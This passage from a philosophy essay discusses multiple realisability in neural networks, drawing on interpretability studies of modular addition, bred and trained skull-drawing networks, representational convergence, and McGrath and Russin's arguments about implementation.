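In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a ring of 59 and found that some did not use the clock method. One design had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that lets one input scale the effect of another, which amounts to multiplying them. The other had constant attention, so it could only add the inputs and pass the result through simple units that turn negative values into zero. Such units can easily give the same output for both ends of a diameter, which is what the pizza method requires. Both designs learned to add perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles.

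Zhong and colleagues devised two tests to distinguish the methods. In the pizza method, a small change to either input has the same effect on an answer's score, which is generally not true of the clock method. A measure of this symmetry was 99 per cent for the network with constant attention and 33 per cent for the one with ordinary attention. The pizza method should also give weaker scores when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, as the network with constant attention did. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in that network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

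The network made up for the method's weakness by using several circles. On its three main circles, each number was 17, 3 and 44 places on from the last, respectively. Numbers 26 apart are nearly opposite each other on the first circle, as are numbers 10 apart on the second and 2 apart on the third, so a pair that is ambiguous on one circle is clear on another. With only one circle left in place, the network got 33 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91 per cent.

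Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention gradually between the two designs. Weak attention produced pizzas, strong attention produced clocks, and wider networks needed stronger attention to produce clocks. They argue that a network tends to use whichever method suits its more powerful components. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods, while others used neither and arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks met the team's strict standard for a circular arrangement, and the share was about 12 per cent or less among deeper ones.

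These results looked like good evidence that a single ability can have different realisers in the functional sense. The task, training data and hardware were all the same, and a modest change in network design produced a different method.

### One algorithm behind both?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. On a clock face, the answer's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify it. For 7 + 8, the remainder after division by 3 is 0, which leaves 3, 6, 9 and 12. The remainder after division by 4 is 3, which leaves 3, 7 and 11, so the answer is 3, the only number on both lists.

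This works for 12, which is 3 × 4, but 59 and 113 are prime and have no such factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate groups instead. Suppose one circle has the hours in their usual order and puts the answer near 3, so it could be 2, 3 or 4. On another circle, each hour is five places on from the last, so the neighbours of 3 are 10 and 8. If this circle also puts the answer near 3, the candidates are 10, 3 and 8. Again, only 3 is on both lists.

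They trained networks of several designs, with one to four layers, on many sizes of ring. In every design, nearly all first-layer neurons responded to the numbers in a simple wave. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, the networks generally stayed as accurate. They also proved that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the ring's size, and their trained networks followed this pattern. On a ring of 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred step sizes that gave exact groups. Simple one-layer networks use every possible step size. Adding a layer or letting the network learn its own encoding of the inputs cuts the number sharply, but the team doesn't know why.

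A second paper by many of the same authors goes further. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined how the first layer of neurons arranged all possible pairs of numbers in one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong's team had trained. In both networks the pairs formed a flat disc, which is what averaging positions on a circle produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

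They did find a different arrangement in networks that received the two inputs side by side instead of adding them. There the pairs formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the position of each number separate. Adding the two positions together turns the torus into the disc, so they regard these networks as members of the same family too.

This is strong evidence against a sharp division between clocks and pizzas, but some differences remain. Zhong's symmetry test gave 99 per cent for one design and 33 per cent for the other, so the inputs must affect the outputs differently somewhere. Not all researchers have adopted the unified account. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still describes the clock and the pizza as distinct solutions.

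He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained simpler networks, with two layers and 512 neurons, to add on a ring of 23. Each neuron settled on one of the 11 possible step sizes. Which one depended on the neuron's random starting weights, because the step size that began with a slight advantage grew fastest. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but the noise cancels out when all 512 contribute, much as in a majority vote. Two such networks trained from different random starts could therefore add in the same way overall, even if the same neuron used a different step size in each.

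### At which grain do the networks differ?

Whether these networks use different mechanisms depends on how detailed the description is, as it did for crows and monkeys. The table compares the three methods, using Zhong's original descriptions of the clock and the pizza.

| What we describe | Stored table | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Adding on a ring | Adding on a ring | Adding on a ring |
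| The general strategy | Finding a pair in a list | Combining clues from several circles | Combining clues from several circles |
| How two numbers combine | They don't | By multiplying positions | By averaging positions and finding a diameter |
| Step sizes of the circles | No circles | Vary between training runs | Vary between training runs |

Like the length of a watch's hands, the step size doesn't affect how the method works. It only changes which numbers are neighbours on a circle. The difference between multiplying and averaging matters more, because it affects how each network works and which pairs are difficult for it. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, training seldom produces this difference. Adding on a ring would then still be multiply *realisable* by clocks and pizzas, since anyone could build a clock network by hand, but trained networks would provide less multiple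 *realisation* than Zhong's results suggested.

The table of stored answers is a much clearer case, because it shares only the task with the circular methods. McCracken and colleagues place their algorithm at Marr's level of the task. That seems too high, since the stored table performs the same task without their algorithm, as does a person who adds 7 and 8 to get 15 and then subtracts 12. Their algorithm belongs at Marr's middle level, as a coarse description of how the networks get their answers. It covers both the clock and the pizza but rules out other ways of adding.

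### Two drawings of one skull

Modular addition has a definite right answer and a neat structure, and both may push networks towards similar methods. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found much greater differences between two networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the location of a point and gives its colour, so its responses to all possible inputs form an image. Researchers can also draw what each neuron contributes as a separate image.

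One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed a user 15 images, the user picked the ones she liked, and a program produced altered versions of the networks that generated them. Over many generations, users arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it to copy the skull by the usual method of making many small corrections, and the resulting picture looks identical.

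The two networks are very different inside. In the bred one, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and remains in later ones, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network is a patchwork until the last layer, where symmetry first appears. When Kumar and colleagues changed single weights in the bred network, the skull opened its mouth or winked. Similar changes to the trained network only distorted the picture. The researchers call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because it splits one idea into unconnected pieces, and "entangled", because features that should be independent affect each other.

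The trained network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. A serious limitation is that the evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Also, people had selected the bred network's ancestors over many generations, while the trained network only had to copy the finished picture.

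The step from skulls to language models is speculative. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 model whose success at adding up objects depended on what the objects were. They accept that such signs can fade in larger models but argue that the disorder may remain. That could be true, but it means good performance doesn't count against their hypothesis, so researchers have to test it by looking inside the models. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) does this with artificial data made up of separable parts. In one test, a network that kept the parts separate would need only 10 dimensions to represent them, and one that combined them would need 242. The transformers tended to keep the parts separate. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) instead takes up Kumar's worry and proposes an extra training signal as a remedy.

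The two skull networks pose a problem for a behavioural criterion, because their outputs match for every input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that two representations can be equivalent to an observer and still differ when someone intervenes on them. But learning is also behaviour. If Kumar and colleagues are right, the bred network should learn to draw a smiling skull more easily, and a tester could discover this without looking inside. Coelho Mollo's requirement of adaptivity would then favour the bred network, whereas a criterion based only on present outputs would treat the two as equal.

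### Do good models end up alike?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even when their designs differ and one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we perceive is a shadow of a deeper reality. They argue that models converge because they are all learning the structure of the same world. The hypothesis is almost the opposite of Kumar's, since it implies that better performance brings better representations.

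Two models rarely have matching neurons, so researchers compare which items each model represents as similar. Suppose a vision model processes 1,000 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For a photograph of a spaniel, the vision model's ten nearest neighbours might be mostly other dogs. If the language model's ten nearest neighbours for the spaniel's caption include six of the same items, the overlap is 60 per cent. Averaging the overlap across all the items gives a score for the pair of models. The measure doesn't depend on what the models are made of, so in principle it could also compare a model with a brain.

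*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and counts similarities between models and the human brain as part of it. But researchers do not agree on what the representations are converging towards, and several tests have narrowed the claim.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested how much of the similarity is due to chance. Large models can get high similarity scores even when their representations have little in common, and shuffling the items shows how high a score chance alone would give. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for chance largely removed the growth in overall similarity with model size, but larger models still matched more closely on which items are near neighbours. For example, larger models are more alike in placing spaniels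 near terriers, but not much more alike in how far apart they place the two or in the overall arrangement.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains why studies have reached different conclusions. The hypothesis is that representations agree in a very strong sense, but its main evidence, the overlap between neighbours, shows only a much weaker kind of agreement. The overlap also depends on the size of the test set. Among 100 photographs, a spaniel's ten nearest neighbours may include any animal, but among 100,000 they may all be spaniels on grass. The overlap falls as the set grows, at least partly because the ten neighbours cover a smaller region. This is the problem of grain again, and here researchers can measure its effect.

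The similarity may also have causes other than training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. On one measure of similarity, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, and trained models scored 0.612. Training therefore made the models less alike, and much of their similarity must come from their shared design. The trained models represented their inputs similarly but reasoned about them differently.

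*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that even genuine structural similarity between models would not prove that they share representations, because it doesn't settle what a state represents. For example, a state that is active for dogs and for foxes seen at dusk might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or "dog or fox at dusk". Two models could arrange photographs in the same way whichever is correct.

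If all successful models did converge, there would be fewer functional realisers of intelligence than people tend to assume. Convergence would not affect the structural reading, since a crow and a chip could organise their representations of the world in the same way. But most of the evidence comes from artificial networks that learned from human text and pictures, and it shows at most partial convergence, so it is a poor guide to what intelligent systems in general must have in common.

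### Multiple realisability does not make mechanisms irrelevant

Some defenders of multiple realisability have concluded that if intelligence doesn't depend on one mechanism, studying the insides of brains is irrelevant to explaining it. The same might seem true of networks. McGrath and Russin (2024) argue in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that this conclusion confuses two kinds of autonomy, or independence.

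McGrath and Russin think that multiple realisability, given some plausible further premises, supports ontological autonomy, the claim that psychological kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state. They argue that methodological autonomy, the claim that scientists can and should study the mind without studying the brain, doesn't follow. Even if no particular material is essential to the mind, studying one may still be a good way to find out how minds work.

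McGrath and Russin illustrate the point with chess. People can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts on sand or on a screen, so a pawn doesn't have to be any particular kind of object. Someone who knows the rules can study pawn strategy without caring what the pawns are made of. But suppose an observer has never seen chess and has to work out the rules by watching. On an ordinary board, the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they move in the same way. Coconuts might not offer this clue, but it is still useful on an ordinary board. McGrath and Russin think cognitive scientists are in this observer's position.

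One weakness of the analogy is that manufacturers make pawns look alike to help the players, whereas nobody designed neurons to help scientists. Parts of a brain that look alike may therefore do different jobs. Clues from a mechanism can still be useful, but they need testing, as Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by removing waves.

Modular addition also suggests that McGrath and Russin concede too much in their analogy when they say that physical details can teach a chess strategist nothing new because she already knows the rules. Researchers knew all the rules of modular addition in advance, yet they still had to look inside a network to learn whether it was using a table, a clock or a pizza. A theory of cognition usually has to explain both what a system does and how it does it.

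McGrath and Russin use the same distinction against Bechtel and Mundale, who argue that if mental states were multiply realised, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology. Since neuroscience has plainly contributed to psychology, they conclude that mental states are not multiply realised. McGrath and Russin accept that neuroscience has contributed but deny that multiple realisation would make it irrelevant. The argument would fail for clocks as well, since an apprentice can learn a good deal about timekeeping by taking apart a pendulum clock, even though quartz watches exist.

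### "Mere implementation"

In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a famous criticism of neural networks, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They held that thinking works by manipulating symbols according to rules, as in Fodor's language of thought. As McGrath and Russin present the argument, a neural network can at best implement such a system, as a chip implements a program. If so, psychologists need to study only the program and can ignore networks, however well they perform.

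McGrath and Russin think the criticism is partly right. Some enthusiasts in the 1980s wanted to abandon symbols and rules altogether. The success of networks doesn't justify that, because a network might succeed by learning something like the structures that linguists and psychologists already describe. Language models provide some evidence of this, since researchers have recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from their internal states.

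But McGrath and Russin reply that "*not all implementation is 'mere'*". In a strict sense, a system implements a theory only if the theory specifies every step in advance, as the rules of chess do. We can then learn nothing about the theory from the system, because a system that departed from the theory would not be implementing it. In a looser sense, a system implements an idea such as "combining the meanings of words" if it fits that description. Most psychological theories are incomplete, so there are many ways to fit them, and seeing how a network does so can fill in or correct the theory. McGrath and Russin argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn use the loose sense to class networks as implementations, but switch to the strict sense to conclude that we can learn nothing from them.

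The pizza network supports this reply. Suppose a psychologist's whole theory is that the network adds on a ring. The stored table and both circular methods fit that theory in the loose sense. But only the pizza method explains why the network with constant attention gives weaker scores to pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on its circles. Psychologists want to explain behaviour like this, and the explanation came from looking at the implementation.

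Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn could correctly point out that the pizza method is a description at the level of the program, because it can be given without mentioning silicon. This fits the structural reading of multiple realisability. But it doesn't support their case for ignoring networks, since researchers discovered this program by studying one.

McGrath and Russin leave open the stronger claim that theorists will fail to explain human intelligence unless they study implementations. They cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that AI has advanced by giving systems more computing power and data, while attempts to build in human ideas about thinking have done less well. But engineering and explanation have different aims, and a system can work well without anyone understanding it. Modular addition gives the stronger claim only modest support. People were adding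 angles on clock faces for centuries before anyone trained a network, so theorists could have thought of the clock method without examining one, although they could not have known which networks used it.
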